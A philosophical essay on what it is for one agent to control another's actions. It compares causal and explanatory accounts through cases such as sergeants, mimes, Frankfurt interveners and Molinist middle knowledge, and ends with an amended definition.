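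The last point is widely accepted, and not only for mathematics. *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities* (den Boef and van Woudenberg, 2025) discusses explanations from history, linguistics, literary theory and archaeology that don't seem to fit the causal theory. But the ice cream example doesn't separate the two accounts of control. The fact that the path leads to ice cream may be a noncausal part of the explanation, but the desire is presumably one of the causes of the walking. To separate the accounts, we need a case where one agent's action explains another's without causing it.

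Rules seem a promising place to look for non-causal explanations. Stamatiadis-Bréhier discusses a batsman who is out in cricket partly because of how the bowler delivered the ball and partly because the rules count certain events as his being out. Only the first part of this explanation is causal. But being out isn't something the batsman does. A chess player does act when he responds to a check that leaves him only one legal move. The rules make his opponent's move a check without causing it to be one. Yet he makes his move because he has seen hers, so there is a causal path from her action to his, and she controls what he does on either account.

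One agent's action may help explain another's without causing it. Suppose a ban on smoking in doorways takes effect at midnight, and Ben, who hasn't heard about it, is smoking in a doorway. A minute later he is breaking the law, partly because parliament passed it. Parliament didn't cause him to do anything, since he would have smoked there anyway. If breaking the law is one of his actions, parliament's vote helps explain it, so the explanatory account seems to imply that parliament controls that action. That sounds wrong, because parliament controls whether smoking in a doorway is legal but isn't controlling Ben. The causal account does better here because it doesn't have this implication.

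Jenkins could answer that parliament's vote explains why Ben's smoking is illegal, but not why he smokes. On this reply, a controller's actions must explain why the other agent does something, not just why what that agent does *counts* as something.

Companies provide a case for the explanatory account. Dahl allows groups, offices and nation-states to have power and be subject to it, so a company can count as an agent here. When a company's director signs a lease on its behalf, the company thereby leases a building. It leases the building because she signs, not the other way around. But her signing doesn't seem to *cause* the company's action. Given the law and her position, the company's leasing consists of her signing, and nothing further has to happen. It is natural to say that she controls what the company does. The explanatory account implies this, while the causal account has trouble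 with it.

The case isn't decisive. A defender of the causal account could say that the director's decision caused her to sign, and so caused the company to lease the building. The defender might also deny that a company is a second agent, in which case her control of it is more like her control of her own hand. Jenkins's reply about the smoking ban may seem to exclude this case too, since the company acts only because the director's signature counts as its own, but Jenkins can say that the director explains the whole of the company's action, while parliament explains only the legal status of Ben's. Ben would have stood in the doorway and smoked even if there had been no ban, whereas the company would have done nothing about the building without the signature.

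Omissions are a more ordinary case. Suppose the sergeant goes to lunch without dismissing the recruits, and they stand in the rain for an hour. They stood there because he didn't dismiss them, and he seems to have controlled them by not doing so. Some philosophers think a physical process must connect a cause to its effect, and none connects the sergeant's omission to what the recruits did. If these philosophers are right, his omission explains what the recruits did without causing it, and the case favors the explanatory account. But the recruits would have left if he had dismissed them, so if counterfactual dependence is enough for causation, his omission is also a cause and the two accounts agree.

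Both still have to count a failure to call out as something the sergeant did. That may be reasonable if he left the recruits standing on purpose, but less so if he forgot them. The colonel didn't dismiss them either, and they would have left if he had. If the sergeant's omission explains why they stood in the rain, it is not obvious why the colonel's doesn't.

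## Explaining without controlling, and controlling without acting

If the sergeant and the colonel both help to explain why the recruits stood in the rain, then on the explanatory account both men controlled them. The account may be wrong to count both, and omissions aren't the only cases where it may count too many controllers. People's actions constantly explain what other people do, and much of this doesn't look like control. The account may also leave some controllers out, because one person can seem to have another under control while doing nothing.

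### The mime and the passer-by

Robbie, the commenter who proposed the causal account, thought that imitation was a problem for both accounts. Suppose a street mime follows a man who is walking home and copies his movements, so that when he limps, she limps. His movements explain hers and not the other way round, but he doesn't know she is there, and it sounds odd to say that he is controlling her. Her decision to imitate him also helps to explain her movements, but as Robbie pointed out, that doesn't obviously stop his movements from explaining them too.

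In the comments on *I Wanna Have Control*, Jenkins replied that she was tempted to think people who decide to imitate someone are letting that person's actions control theirs. This is partly right, because while the mime is copying the man, she has given up deciding when to limp and where to look.

The reply is that the man's *actions* control the mime, whereas the explanatory account says that the man himself does. Suppose he now sees her in a shop window and realizes what she is doing. He hops, and she hops. He seems to have gained control of her only now, although his movements explain hers exactly as they did before. The difference is that he can now choose his movements for their effect on hers.

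Jenkins can say that the person being copied controlled the mime all along and now does so knowingly. She already accepts that control can be unintentional, so she concedes little by saying this. She can add that the mime also controls something, since the mime decides whether to copy him at all.

### Advice, directions and insults

A driver asks a farmer about the road ahead. He tells her the bridge is down, and she turns back. His words help explain why, but few people would say he controlled her. tsvibt similarly worries that some definitions of control imply that a message controls anyone who receives it and updates their beliefs by a rule. tsvibt thinks that might be right but finds it a little counterintuitive.

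Now suppose the bridge is fine, and the farmer lied because he dislikes traffic. He clearly did control her, even though she heard the same words and reasoned in the same way. Her route now depends on what he wants, whereas with an honest farmer it depended on the state of the bridge, which he only reported. But the honest farmer could have lied too, so he had the same power over her.

An adviser's power also depends on the person who gets the advice. One patient does whatever her doctor says, while another reads the medical studies first. If the second patient stops taking a drug, the studies may explain her decision at least as well as the doctor's advice does.

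People who follow directions often don't weigh them in this way. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, gives the example of looking for a document in a shared office while a colleague directs the search by phone. She suggests the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her own desk, where the document is. Story argues that someone who complies with a direction typically adopts the other person's intention and acts on it without deliberating separately. This may be why directing someone looks more like control than advising them does.

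Suppose a passenger needs to reach a pharmacy before it closes and directs the driver to turn left. The passenger's need for medicine explains why the driver turns. If the passenger is instead asleep, and the driver notices an empty pill bottle and heads for the pharmacy, that need still explains the turn, but the passenger isn't controlling the driver. The explanatory account gets this right because its test is whether X's *actions* explain Y's, not whether X's reasons do.

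Insults are a harder case for Jenkins. A man in a bar insults a stranger, and she hits him. His insult explains why she hit him, but if he blurted it out without thinking, it seems wrong to say that he controlled her. She may have deliberated even less than someone who follows directions, so a lack of deliberation can't be enough for control either.

### Can one person cause another's free act?

Perhaps the insult doesn't explain the blow, because the stranger hit him of her own free will. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave free actions a special place in chains of causes. In a passage quoted in Steward's *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014), they write that we confidently say someone caused a harm when the harm required only normal conditions besides what that person did. If the harm also required another human action or an abnormal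 occurrence, it no longer looks like a mere extension of what the first person did.

An encyclopedia entry with the same title as their book, *Causation in the Law*, illustrates this with a burglary. A police officer comes to the victim's house to investigate and steals the victim's wallet while pretending to look for clues. The burglar causally contributed to the loss of the wallet, because the officer would not have been there otherwise. But the law is unlikely to hold the burglar responsible. On Hart and Honoré's view, when we trace an explanation back from an outcome, we stop when we reach a new and independent cause.

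Ordinary people seem to think this way too. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, about abnormality and choice, are empirically well-founded.

The free choice itself may still have an explanation. Hart and Honoré's principle is about harm that follows from the second person's action, like the loss of the wallet, whereas Jenkins asks what explains the action. When one person gives another a reason to act, for example by a threat or an offer, Hart and Honoré say that the second person acts *because of* what the first did, but they don't regard this as causation in the central sense. Jenkins could welcome this view, since it lets the first person's action explain the second's without causing it in that sense.

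In *Causing Voluntary Actions*, Joel Feinberg (1966) argued that one person can cause another to act voluntarily. He thought that the more predictable an action is, the less it interrupts the causal chain, whether or not it is voluntary. So an insult that would make almost anyone lash out is a better candidate for the cause of a blow than a mild remark that happens to enrage one touchy person.

So Hart and Honoré would say that the stranger hit the man because of his insult, and Feinberg could add that the insult caused her to do it. Neither view helps Jenkins deny that the insult explains the blow. She has to accept that the man controlled the stranger, at least to some extent, or change her account.

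### Adding an intention

Robbie's own fix was to require that X intend to bring about Y's action. With this requirement, the man who blurts out an insult doesn't control the stranger, but he would if he insulted her to get her to hit him so that he could sue her.

Jenkins's objection, that control can be unintentional, doesn't depend on newborns. A mother might flinch whenever her son climbs higher up a tree, and he might watch her face and stay on the low branches. She may be trying hard to hide her fear, but her flinching still seems to control how high he goes.

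Adding the intention may not be enough for control either. Suppose Ann wants Ben to go home, so she tells him a ghost story to frighten him away. He finds it so boring that he goes home. His leaving depended on her story, and she told it to make him leave, but she was lucky that it worked.

In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd describes Frankie, a baseball player whose luck resembles Ann's. Frankie usually strikes out. One day he shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. His intention leads to what he intended, but Shepherd denies that he exercised control, because Frankie couldn't have coped if the pitch had been slightly faster or an inch higher. Shepherd thinks an agent in control can carry out the same intention repeatedly, even when circumstances change. He is writing about people's control over their own behavior, but Ann falls short in the same way, because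 Ben might have stayed to hear the end if she had told the story a little better.

### Steering between several options

Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Elbow Room*, proposed that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever state in B's normal range A wants. Someone with a radio-controlled model plane can make it climb, dive or turn. Dennett doesn't think causal influence is enough for control. Once a spacecraft has flown out of radio range, NASA's engineers can no longer monitor it and correct its course, so they no longer control it, even though their earlier actions still affect where it is.

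This seems to explain why insulting the stranger doesn't give the man control over her. He can make her angry, but he can't make her sit down, laugh or buy him a drink. The sergeant, by contrast, can make the recruit halt, turn about or march off. Ann's ghost story also fails the test, because she can't reliably get Ben to leave when she wants him to.

Taken literally, though, Dennett's requirement is too strict for control between people. The sergeant can't make the recruit enjoy opera or forgive her brother, and these are surely among her normal states. A blackmailer may get only payment and silence from a banker. The natural remedy is to specify which options the control covers. The sergeant controls whether the recruit halts or turns, but not whether she forgives her brother.

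Once we do this, some provokers turn out to be controllers after all. A bully may know exactly which remark will make a classmate lash out and which will make him walk away. The bully can choose which remark to make, so he controls whether the classmate lashes out or walks away. That seems right, and it makes no difference that the classmate would hate to have anyone control these actions.

Dennett's definition still relies on explanation, because "drive" suggests it. If Ada drove her copy Bea into a state just by writing on her own whiteboard, Bea would be driving Ada too. To rule this out, we have to say that A drives B into a state only if B is in that state *because* of something A does.

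### Which part of the action?

Jenkins could ask what exactly X's action explains about Y's, instead of adding a condition. tsvibt gives a useful example, in which a general controls what privates do by controlling how their commander controls them. tsvibt calls this transmission, and contrasts it with an optimizer that makes a piece of code run faster. The faster code still does everything it did before, so the optimizer hasn't controlled what the code does. tsvibt admits that this isn't entirely right, because people may find new uses for faster code.

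A typing teacher is a human version of the optimizer. Suppose a clerk takes lessons and now finishes his letters by noon instead of three o'clock. The letters are the same as they would have been without the lessons. The teacher's work explains when he finishes them but not what he writes, so she controls at most their timing.

The same question helps with the earlier cases. The man insulted the stranger rather than asking her the time, which explains why she did something hostile rather than finishing her drink. It doesn't explain why she hit him rather than complaining to the barman. The mime limps rather than strides because the passer-by does, but this doesn't explain why she is copying people rather than having lunch. The burglar's crime explains why the police officer was in the house, but not why the officer stole.

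The burglar broke into this house rather than the one next door, which explains why the officer stole this victim's wallet rather than the neighbor's. So it seems that the burglar controlled whose wallet the officer stole. That sounds strange, because the burglar knew nothing about the officer's habits. But a burglar who did know about them could use them to choose the officer's victim, just as the passer-by could make the mime hop once he had noticed her.

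Provokers and burglars do control something, and asking which part of an action X explains shows how little. That is more informative than a plain yes or no. *Causation in the Law* describes a way of comparing the size of causal contributions, which it traces to Lewis. One thing contributes more than another if smaller changes to it would have made bigger differences to the outcome. If we apply this to control, the sergeant has a lot of it, since a different word would have sent the recruit the other way. The provoker has little, since a slightly ruder or politer insult would probably have led to much the same blow.

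Treating control as explanation also makes it easier to say how far control passes down a chain. Suppose the general orders the commander to take a hill by nightfall, and the commander sends the privates up the eastern path. The general's order explains why a private is climbing this hill rather than the next one, but not why she is on the eastern path rather than the western one. So the general controls which hill she climbs, and the commander controls which path she takes. If the general had also told the commander to lose as few soldiers as possible, and the eastern path was safer, then the general would partly control her path too. tsvibt calls this criterial delegation, which means controlling others by setting a criterion that they will apply.

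Sometimes control doesn't pass down the chain. If the general orders the commander to get a haircut, he controls something the commander does, and the commander controls what the privates do. But ordering the haircut doesn't give the general control over what the privates do.

### The intervener who never intervenes

Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes someone who seems to control another person without doing anything. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this unless he has to, so he waits. If Jones were about to decide on something else, Black would step in and make sure that Jones performed the action. As it happens, Jones decides to perform it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in.

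Frankfurt used the story to argue that people can be responsible for things they couldn't have avoided doing. It is also a problem for the claim that control requires explanation. On Dennett's definition, Black controls Jones, since he has arranged things so that he can get Jones to do what he wants whatever Jones decides. But nothing Black does explains why Jones acts as he does, so on the explanatory account Black doesn't control him.

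Climenhaga and Rubio discuss a version in which the intervener acts in advance. God arranges for a man named Cuthbert to face a choice about whether to buy an iguana, and sets up a mechanism that will cause him to buy one if and only if he doesn't decide to on his own. Cuthbert freely decides to buy the iguana, so the mechanism stays idle. In their graph, arrows run to the purchase from both his decision and the mechanism, because both influence it, but no arrow runs from the mechanism to his decision.

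Climenhaga and Rubio treat the purchase as having two independent explanations, one inside Cuthbert and one outside him. If they are right, God's setting up the mechanism explains the purchase, and the explanatory account implies that God controls it. But "because a mechanism would have made him" is a poor answer to why Cuthbert bought an iguana, though a better one to why he was bound to end up buying one. When two executioners both shoot a prisoner, both bullets do some damage, whereas only Cuthbert's decision does anything to bring about the purchase.

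Climenhaga and Rubio's condition for full explanation requires influences that guarantee the result, and a backup that doesn't act can meet this condition. Jenkins could reasonably also require that whatever explains an action contributed to it on that occasion. God didn't control Cuthbert's decision on either view, and on the stricter one God also didn't control his buying the iguana, though God had made sure that he would.

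### Two logical forms of control

The difference between controlling what someone does and controlling how things turn out has a counterpart in logic. Logicians who study "bringing it about" write E_x p for "agent x brings it about that p" and A_x p for "agent x tries to bring it about that p". In *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, Bottazzi and Troquard use these symbols to describe a strong and a weak form of control between agents.

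A typical case of strong control has the form

E_x E_y p.

If x is the sergeant, y the recruit, and p the statement that she is standing still, the formula means that the sergeant brings it about that the recruit brings it about that she is standing still. In this logic, whatever an agent brings about is the case, so the formula implies both that she brings it about that she is standing still and that she is standing still. If he had grabbed her and held her in place, he would have brought it about that she was standing still, but not that *she* brought it about.

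Weak control, when it succeeds, can take the form

E_x (A_y p → p) ∧ A_y p.

Bottazzi and Troquard borrow an example from the logician Dag Elgesem, whose one-year-old son is learning to eat with a spoon. The boy sometimes misses his mouth, and when he does, his father, who is watching, puts the food in for him. Let x be the father, y the boy, and p the statement that the boy has food in his mouth. The first part of the formula means that the father brings it about that if the boy tries to get food into his mouth, he has food in his mouth. The second part means that the boy tries. Together they imply p.

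The formula is true even when the boy manages on his own and his father only watches. It doesn't imply that the father makes him try, and Bottazzi and Troquard stress that weak control involves neither coercion nor mind control. The boy wants to eat anyway, and his father controls whether he succeeds. Weak control can be unfriendly too, as when a driver speeds up slightly whenever the driver beside him tries to move into his lane.

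The strong form is closer to what Jenkins had in mind. Her account is about control over another agent's actions, and it is hard to see how the sergeant could bring it about that the recruit halts unless something he did explained why she halts. Elgesem's father is more like God in the story of the iguana. He doesn't control the boy's attempts to eat, so the explanatory account doesn't have to say that he does.

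### Guidance without alternatives

Bottazzi and Troquard connect weak control with a distinction drawn by the philosopher John Martin Fischer. Suppose a car steers normally when the driver turns the wheel right, but a fault makes it go right when she turns the wheel left too. If she steers right, she has what Fischer calls guidance control, because her steering takes the car to the right. But she doesn't have regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go left.

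People can have this sort of fault too. Suppose a corporal would have called "halt" if the sergeant had not, and the sergeant couldn't have stopped him. The sergeant calls first, and the recruit halts because of his call, but she would have halted whatever the sergeant did. So he guided her halting but had no regulative control over whether she halted.

The explanatory account concerns why Y did what she did, so it is an account of guidance control. Black, by contrast, does nothing that guides Jones's action, but he has the means to produce it. So it is more useful to ask what kind of control the sergeant and Black each have than to ask which of them "really" has control.

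### The boss, the assistant and the veto

In offices, people often get their way without asking. Suppose an assistant books his boss into the kind of hotel she likes before she has mentioned the trip. If she once complained about a noisy hotel, or promoted his predecessor for guessing what she wanted, her past actions help explain the booking. She may also have set a criterion for him to apply, which would make this a case of tsvibt's criterial delegation, and the explanatory account covers that too.

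But it may be the boss's first day. The assistant has never met her, and he chooses an expensive hotel because he assumes that bosses like them and that she could fire him. Nothing she has done explains his choice. Like the shopkeeper who pays a gang before it asks, he is responding to what someone wants and could do.

This differs from the case of the sleeping passenger. The driver would have gone to the pharmacy even for a friend who had no power over him, whereas the assistant books an expensive hotel only because his boss has power over him. So her *having* control explains what he does, although she hasn't used it. She may not even like expensive hotels, in which case she has little control in the sense of getting what she wants.

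A supervisor who can veto a clerk's letters has a more limited kind of control. If she reads a letter and lets it go out, her decision helps explain why the clerk sends it, but not why he wrote what he did. If she doesn't read it, she still has control over whether it goes out, since she could have stopped it. If she is away and nobody can reach her, she doesn't have that control.

The supervisor's veto lets her stop any letter but not produce one. Still, if she rejects every draft until the clerk writes what she wants, her rejections will explain the wording of the final letter. A clerk who knows she will do this may write what she wants the first time.

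### Having control and using it

Jenkins doesn't distinguish having control from using it. She begins by asking what counts as *having* control over someone's actions, then describes two people *controlling* each other, and ends by saying who is *in* control. Her account fits "controlling" best. A sergeant who is silent for a minute still has control of his recruits, although none of his calls explains what they do during that minute.

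Shepherd treats the two separately and measures how much control someone has by how often they would succeed. Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, gets within an inch of it 46 times, and gets within five inches 82 times. How much control he has therefore depends on how exact he needs to be and which circumstances we include. We could measure a sergeant's control over a recruit in the same way. Perhaps 98 of his 100 calls would get her to halt, but only 60 would get her to halt within one pace. Both numbers might be lower on a windy day.

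*The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021) applies a capacity-based idea to control between agents. It starts from the ways of influencing an autonomous agent and works out when influence leads to control. On this approach, having control over what someone does means being able to influence their choice. For example, a parent who wants a child to eat fruit can put the cookies on a high shelf. The child still chooses whatever she likes best from what she can reach. If the parent leaves the cookies on the table one day, the parent has the same capacity but doesn't use it.

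Capacities can account for the cases of Black, the silent sergeant and the supervisor who doesn't read the letters, but we can't tell from them who controlled what on a particular occasion. Black has the same capacity whether Jones decides alone or Black has to step in. If two officers can each order a recruit to halt and one does, both have the capacity but only one uses it. To tell which one, we need to know whose action explains her halting.

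### An amended account

The explanatory account can make room for all this if it specifies the options and separates controlling from having control:

- X controls Y's doing F rather than G just in case X does one thing rather than another, and this explains why Y does F rather than G.
- X has control over whether Y does F or G just in case X is able to do something that would explain Y's doing F, and is also able to do something that would explain Y's doing G.

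The sergeant who called "halt" just before the corporal could controlled the recruit's halting, but he didn't have control over whether she halted. Black had at least part of what the second definition requires, since he could have made Jones act, though he may not have been able to make him refrain. Both definitions allow for degrees. Someone has more control if they can settle more of what Y does, or settle it more reliably.

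The second definition differs from the counterfactual account, even though it is stated in terms of what *would* explain Y's action. It doesn't count two agents whose actions necessarily match as controlling each other, because neither one's raising a hand would explain the other's.

Two people can, however, *have* control over each other at the same time. Suppose two roommates each know what to say to get the other to wash the dishes or to leave them in the sink. Each then has control over whether the other washes them, even on evenings when neither says anything. So having control is not asymmetric, even if controlling a particular action is. This may be why it is natural to say that two business partners control each other. The statement describes what each could do, without implying that their actions explain each other.

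The amended account doesn't require intention. When X acts in order to get Y to do F, we can call the control deliberate, and this is the kind people usually resent. But the passer-by still controls how the mime walks, and the burglar still controls whose wallet the police officer steals, though neither of them knows it. Someone who can't accept this could reserve the word "control" for the deliberate kind, but they would then have to deny that the mother who flinches controls how high her son climbs.

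## Control through knowing what someone would freely do

Unlike the mother who flinches, who doesn't know that she controls how high her son climbs, the God of Molinism deliberately governs people by using knowledge of what each of them would freely do. This case, the subject of Zimmerman's talk at St Andrews, is a hard test for Jenkins's account because it isn't obvious whether governing people this way is controlling them.

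### Middle knowledge

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, wanted to combine the belief that God plans everything that happens with the belief that people often act freely in what philosophers call the libertarian sense. Acting freely in this sense requires that nothing causally determines what a person does.

His solution relies on statements such as "if a serpent tempted Eve, she would freely sin". Philosophers often call these counterfactuals of freedom, but since a serpent did tempt Eve, "conditionals of freedom" is a better name. In Molina's theory, God's knowledge and choices come in an order, though not an order in time. Climenhaga and Rubio describe four stages:

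1. God knows all necessary truths.
2. God knows all the true conditionals of freedom.
3. God decides whom to create and in what circumstances.
4. God knows everything that will actually happen.

Molina called the second stage "middle knowledge" because it lies between knowledge of necessary truths and knowledge of what depends on God's will. In *An Anti-Molinist Argument*, Adams (1991) remarks that anyone with middle knowledge could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent.

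Even so, middle knowledge has limits. If Eve would give in to any animal that tempted her, God can't get her to resist by choosing a different animal. Molinists disagree about how much this matters. Adams reports that Francisco Suárez found it "incredible" that God could not obtain just about any free act in this way, while Alvin Plantinga argues that the best patterns of free action may be out of God's reach. So when Bergmann credits God with "full providential control", he means that God can bring about any free action that someone would perform in some possible circumstances, and sees to it that no other free actions occur. This control doesn't extend to every possible free action.

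### Dust before the Big Bang

Critics had long objected that a God who places people where they will do what God has chosen is manipulating them, and that manipulated people aren't free. According to Bergmann, Zimmerman strengthens this objection in two ways.

Zimmerman first argues that Molinists must allow tiny, apparently irrelevant differences to change what someone would do. His favorite example is a pattern of dust specks in a space-time before the Big Bang. Perhaps Eve would sin if the specks formed one pattern and resist if they formed another. God could then get her to sin by arranging the specks in the first pattern.

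Zimmerman then argues that Molinists must also allow that God could have this power over every possible action of every possible person. He finds it incredible that people under such complete control would be free. He is tempted to say that being free *means*, in part, not being under someone else's complete control, but admits, "I do not see how to prove this."

Bergmann replies to the dust example that a circumstance is relevant to a free choice only if it is part of the agent's mental states or can affect them. So God can't control Eve with dust that makes no difference to her mind. The reply seems right, but as Bergmann says, it doesn't answer the objection about complete control, because God could use serpents instead of dust.

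His main reply to that objection is that controlling every *possible* action is no worse than controlling every *actual* one, which Molinists have always thought God does. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples what to say so that a man will let them take his donkey, and seems to know that the man will freely agree. Zimmerman accepts that this man is free if and only if a completely manipulable person would be. He hopes to persuade people that neither is free, while Bergmann is inclined to think that both are.

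Bergmann adds that "manipulation" suggests bad motives, whereas God's control is benevolent, like a good parent's. Zimmerman is an open theist, which means he thinks God doesn't know in advance what people will freely do. Bergmann argues that this view should lead him to expect a loving God to steer people as far as possible. These points bear on whether God wrongs Eve, but not on whether she is free, since a blackmailer who made a banker give to charity would still be controlling him.

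In a review of *Molinism: The Contemporary Debate*, Kvanvig thinks the two sides have different ideas of freedom. Zimmerman holds that an action isn't free if another person controls it, even if the control isn't causal. William Lane Craig, defending Molinism, asks instead whether the action is "up to me". Kvanvig suggests that Molinists may be closer to compatibilists than people have thought.

### Does God control Eve?

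Suppose that Eve would give in to a serpent but resist a toad, and that God sends the serpent for this reason. Molinists also think that she could have resisted the serpent. Craig (1994), in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, holds that if someone in her position did resist, God's middle knowledge would not have included the conditional that they would give in. God would have known all along that Eve would resist, and would presumably have planned the rest of history differently. Eve's action and God's plan therefore depend counterfactually on each other, so the counterfactual account implies that Eve controls part of God's plan while God controls her. This may be how a talk on Molinism led Jenkins to reject that account.

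The amended explanatory account implies that God controls Eve's sinning. God sent the serpent rather than the toad, and this explains why she sinned rather than resisting. The control is also deliberate.

The last commenter on *I Wanna Have Control* doubted that explanation could settle whether God controls someone by deliberately placing her where she would freely act as she did. Jenkins had said that different realizers can play the role of control. The commenter asked whether such placement counts as a realizer, and "How does it help just to bring in the notion of explanation?" People who disagree about whether God controlled Eve can both use the word "because". Someone who thinks she acted freely might say that she sinned because she decided to and that God only gave her the opportunity, while someone who thinks God controlled her will say that she sinned because God sent the serpent.

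The appeal to explanation does help a little. Suppose there had been no truth about what Eve would do, and God had sent the serpent and waited to see. Sending it would explain why she had the opportunity to sin, but it would explain why she took it only to the extent that serpents are more persuasive than toads. If Molinism is true, sending the serpent guaranteed that she would sin, whereas sending the toad would have guaranteed that she wouldn't. God's choice therefore explains more of what she did than it would without middle knowledge.

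Molinists answer that God does not make the conditionals true. Bergmann calls them "the hand that God was dealt". This is a good answer to the charge that God makes Eve sin, but it doesn't show that God lacks control over her. A blackmailer who finds out that a banker would pay to avoid a scandal can use that fact to control the banker, even though he didn't make it true.

Richard Gale argued that God's use of the conditionals would cancel our freedom. Morriston (2003), in *Does Plantinga's God Have Freedom-Canceling Control Over His Creatures?*, sets out Gale's argument and rejects it. Gale imagines a machine with a button that starts a random process, which may or may not release poison gas into a crowded stadium. He thinks someone who presses the button by accident doesn't cause the resulting deaths, in the sense of "cause" that matters for blame, but someone who presses it knowing that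 the gas would come out does. Gale concludes that God causes everything we do, and controls us much as the puppet master Stromboli controls Pinocchio.

Morriston replies that Stromboli pulls wires, while God relies on what people would freely do. He uses Plantinga's distinction between strong and weak actualization. God strongly actualizes whatever God causes, but only weakly actualizes Eve's sin, by causing her to be in a situation in which, as it happens, she would freely sin. Morriston sees no reason for Plantinga to accept that this weaker control takes away her freedom.

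Jenkins can count both as control, since wires and known conditionals could be different ways of realizing it. She would then disagree with Molinists who deny that God controls Eve, but not with those, like Bergmann, who say that God controls Eve and that Eve is still free. Whether Eve is free needs a separate argument.

### A full explanation of Eve's sin

Climenhaga and Rubio offer an argument that doesn't mention control:

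1. If Molinism is true, some set of facts fully explains both Eve's sinning and everything she does that influences whether she sins.
2. If some set of facts fully explains both a person's action and everything that person does that influences it, the action is not free.
3. So if Molinism is true, Eve does not sin freely.

What goes for Eve's sin goes for every other action, so if the argument works, Molinism leaves no room for free actions at all.

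The first premise follows from the order of the four stages. The conditionals influence what God decides to create, God's decision influences Eve's circumstances, and her circumstances influence what she does. So the conditionals and God's decision are both explanatorily prior to everything she does. Together they also entail that she sins, since God puts her in front of the serpent and she would sin if it tempted her.

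Prior facts that entail an action might not fully explain it if something prior to them influenced both them and the action. For example, a Molinist might say that facts about Eve's essence, which makes her the individual she is, explain both her sin and the conditionals about what she would freely do. Climenhaga and Rubio then add the facts about her essence to the set of prior facts. The enlarged set fully explains her sin and still includes nothing that she does.

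Climenhaga and Rubio aim the second premise at libertarians, who already think that actions aren't free if earlier causes or God's decrees determine them. Most libertarians don't see the same threat in truths about the future. It may already be true that Eve will sin tomorrow, but it is true *because* she will sin, whereas causes and decrees settle what she does before she has any say. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that a person's freedom is at risk when the facts that entail her action are prior to everything she does.

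The premise is more lenient than it may look. It is compatible with Cuthbert buying his iguana freely, because God's mechanism guarantees the purchase but doesn't explain his decision. It also has sensible implications for Garcia, whose decisions depend on where a tiny ball lands on a roulette wheel in his head. His decision isn't free if the ball's landing merely happens to him, but it may be free if the landing *is* his deciding.

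*On Climenhaga and Rubio on Molinism* (2021), a blog post, calls the second premise "obviously false". It argues that Eve's free choice is a fact, so a set of facts that includes her choice and whatever influenced it will always fully explain her sin. But the premise is about sets that also explain her choice, and a choice can't explain itself. The post's other objection, that the premise begs the question, is stronger, because anyone who believes in middle knowledge already believes that some facts fully explain free actions.

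Molinists can therefore reject the premise, but then they have to say why a full explanation by earlier causes takes away freedom while a full explanation by God's decision and a conditional does not. A related problem involves the consequence argument, which says, roughly, that if the past and the laws of nature determine our actions, we can't do otherwise, because neither is up to us. *Molinists (Still) Cannot Endorse the Consequence Argument* (2015) argues that Molinists can't use this argument against determinism, because a parallel argument counts against their own conditionals.

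A Molinist could reply that Eve's sin comes from her own essence, and so from her. But the conditionals about what she would freely do are contingent, so the facts about her essence that explain them must be contingent too. Since Eve did nothing to influence these facts, Climenhaga and Rubio think her having a sinful essence would be a matter of luck. A Molinist could instead give up libertarianism, but keeping libertarian freedom is one of the main reasons for being a Molinist.

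### Two kinds of priority?

The argument descends from one Adams gave in 1991. He argued that, according to Molinism, the conditionals are explanatorily prior to God's decision to create us. That decision is prior to our existence, and our existence is prior to our choices. If priority is transitive, the conditionals are prior to our choices. Adams added that when someone acts freely, nothing prior to her choice and action can be inconsistent with her refraining. But "if a serpent tempted Eve, she would sin" is inconsistent with her resisting the serpent.

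Climenhaga and Rubio think that a full explanation of an action takes away freedom, but that a prior fact ruling out refraining does not do so by itself. Adams's premise would imply that Cuthbert doesn't buy his iguana freely, since God's setting up the mechanism is prior to the purchase and rules out Cuthbert's not buying one.

Craig objected that Adams uses "explanatorily prior" in two senses. God's decision is prior to our existence roughly as a cause is, because we would not exist if God had not decided to create us. The conditionals are prior to God's decision only as reasons, and God might have created us even if they had been different.

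Craig gives an example in which he and his wife decide to have children because they believe that if they had children, the children would come to love God. The truth of this conditional is prior to their decision, which is prior to the children's existence, which is prior to the children's coming to love God. If priority is transitive, then the truth of the conditional is prior to the children's coming to love God. Craig says he doesn't understand what "prior" would mean here. He renewed the objection in *On Hasker's Defense of Anti-Molinism*, arguing that any single sense of "prior" would be either too generic to be transitive or too weak to threaten freedom.

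Climenhaga and Rubio answer that explanatory priority is a general relation, and that causal and metaphysical priority are kinds of it. Some explanations mix the two, as in their example of a bet about birthdays. If we had only a separate notion for each kind of link, we couldn't say that the arithmetic helps to explain why the friend pays.

Craig's example makes sense if "prior" means "influences whether". The fact that the children would come to love God influenced whether they were born, and so whether they came to love God. The conditionals can help explain God's decision to create us even though God might still have created us if they had been different. A reason can help explain a decision that other reasons would have led to anyway, just as the sergeant's call can help explain a halt that the corporal's call would also have produced.

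Adams was more worried about explanatory loops. Eve's sinning might also explain why the conditional about her is true, so that each is prior to the other. Eve would then help to explain God's decision to send the serpent, and she and God would control each other. Adams finds this implausible, because it is hard to see how her action could help explain a truth that was prior even to God's decision to create her. But he doesn't claim to have shown that such loops are impossible, and he tries to make his argument work without assuming that they are.

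### How much of the explanation is God's?

Climenhaga and Rubio's full explanation of Eve's sin includes both God's decision and the truth of the conditional, but only the decision is something God does. God's action therefore only partly explains hers, which doesn't imply that God has only part of the control. The sergeant's call only partly explains why the recruit halts, yet he has a great deal of control over whether she does. Similarly, someone who knows the combination of a safe can open it at will, even if someone else chose the combination.

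A better measure of control is how much an agent's choice settles, given everything that the agent can't choose. If Molinism is true, how much God's choice settles depends on which conditionals about what people would freely do are true, and God doesn't choose which ones are.

| What is true of Eve | What God settles by choosing the animal |
|---|---|
| She would give in to a serpent but resist a toad | Whether she sins |
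| She would give in to either | Only which animal she gives in to |
| There is no truth about what she would do | Which animal tempts her, and perhaps how likely she is to sin |

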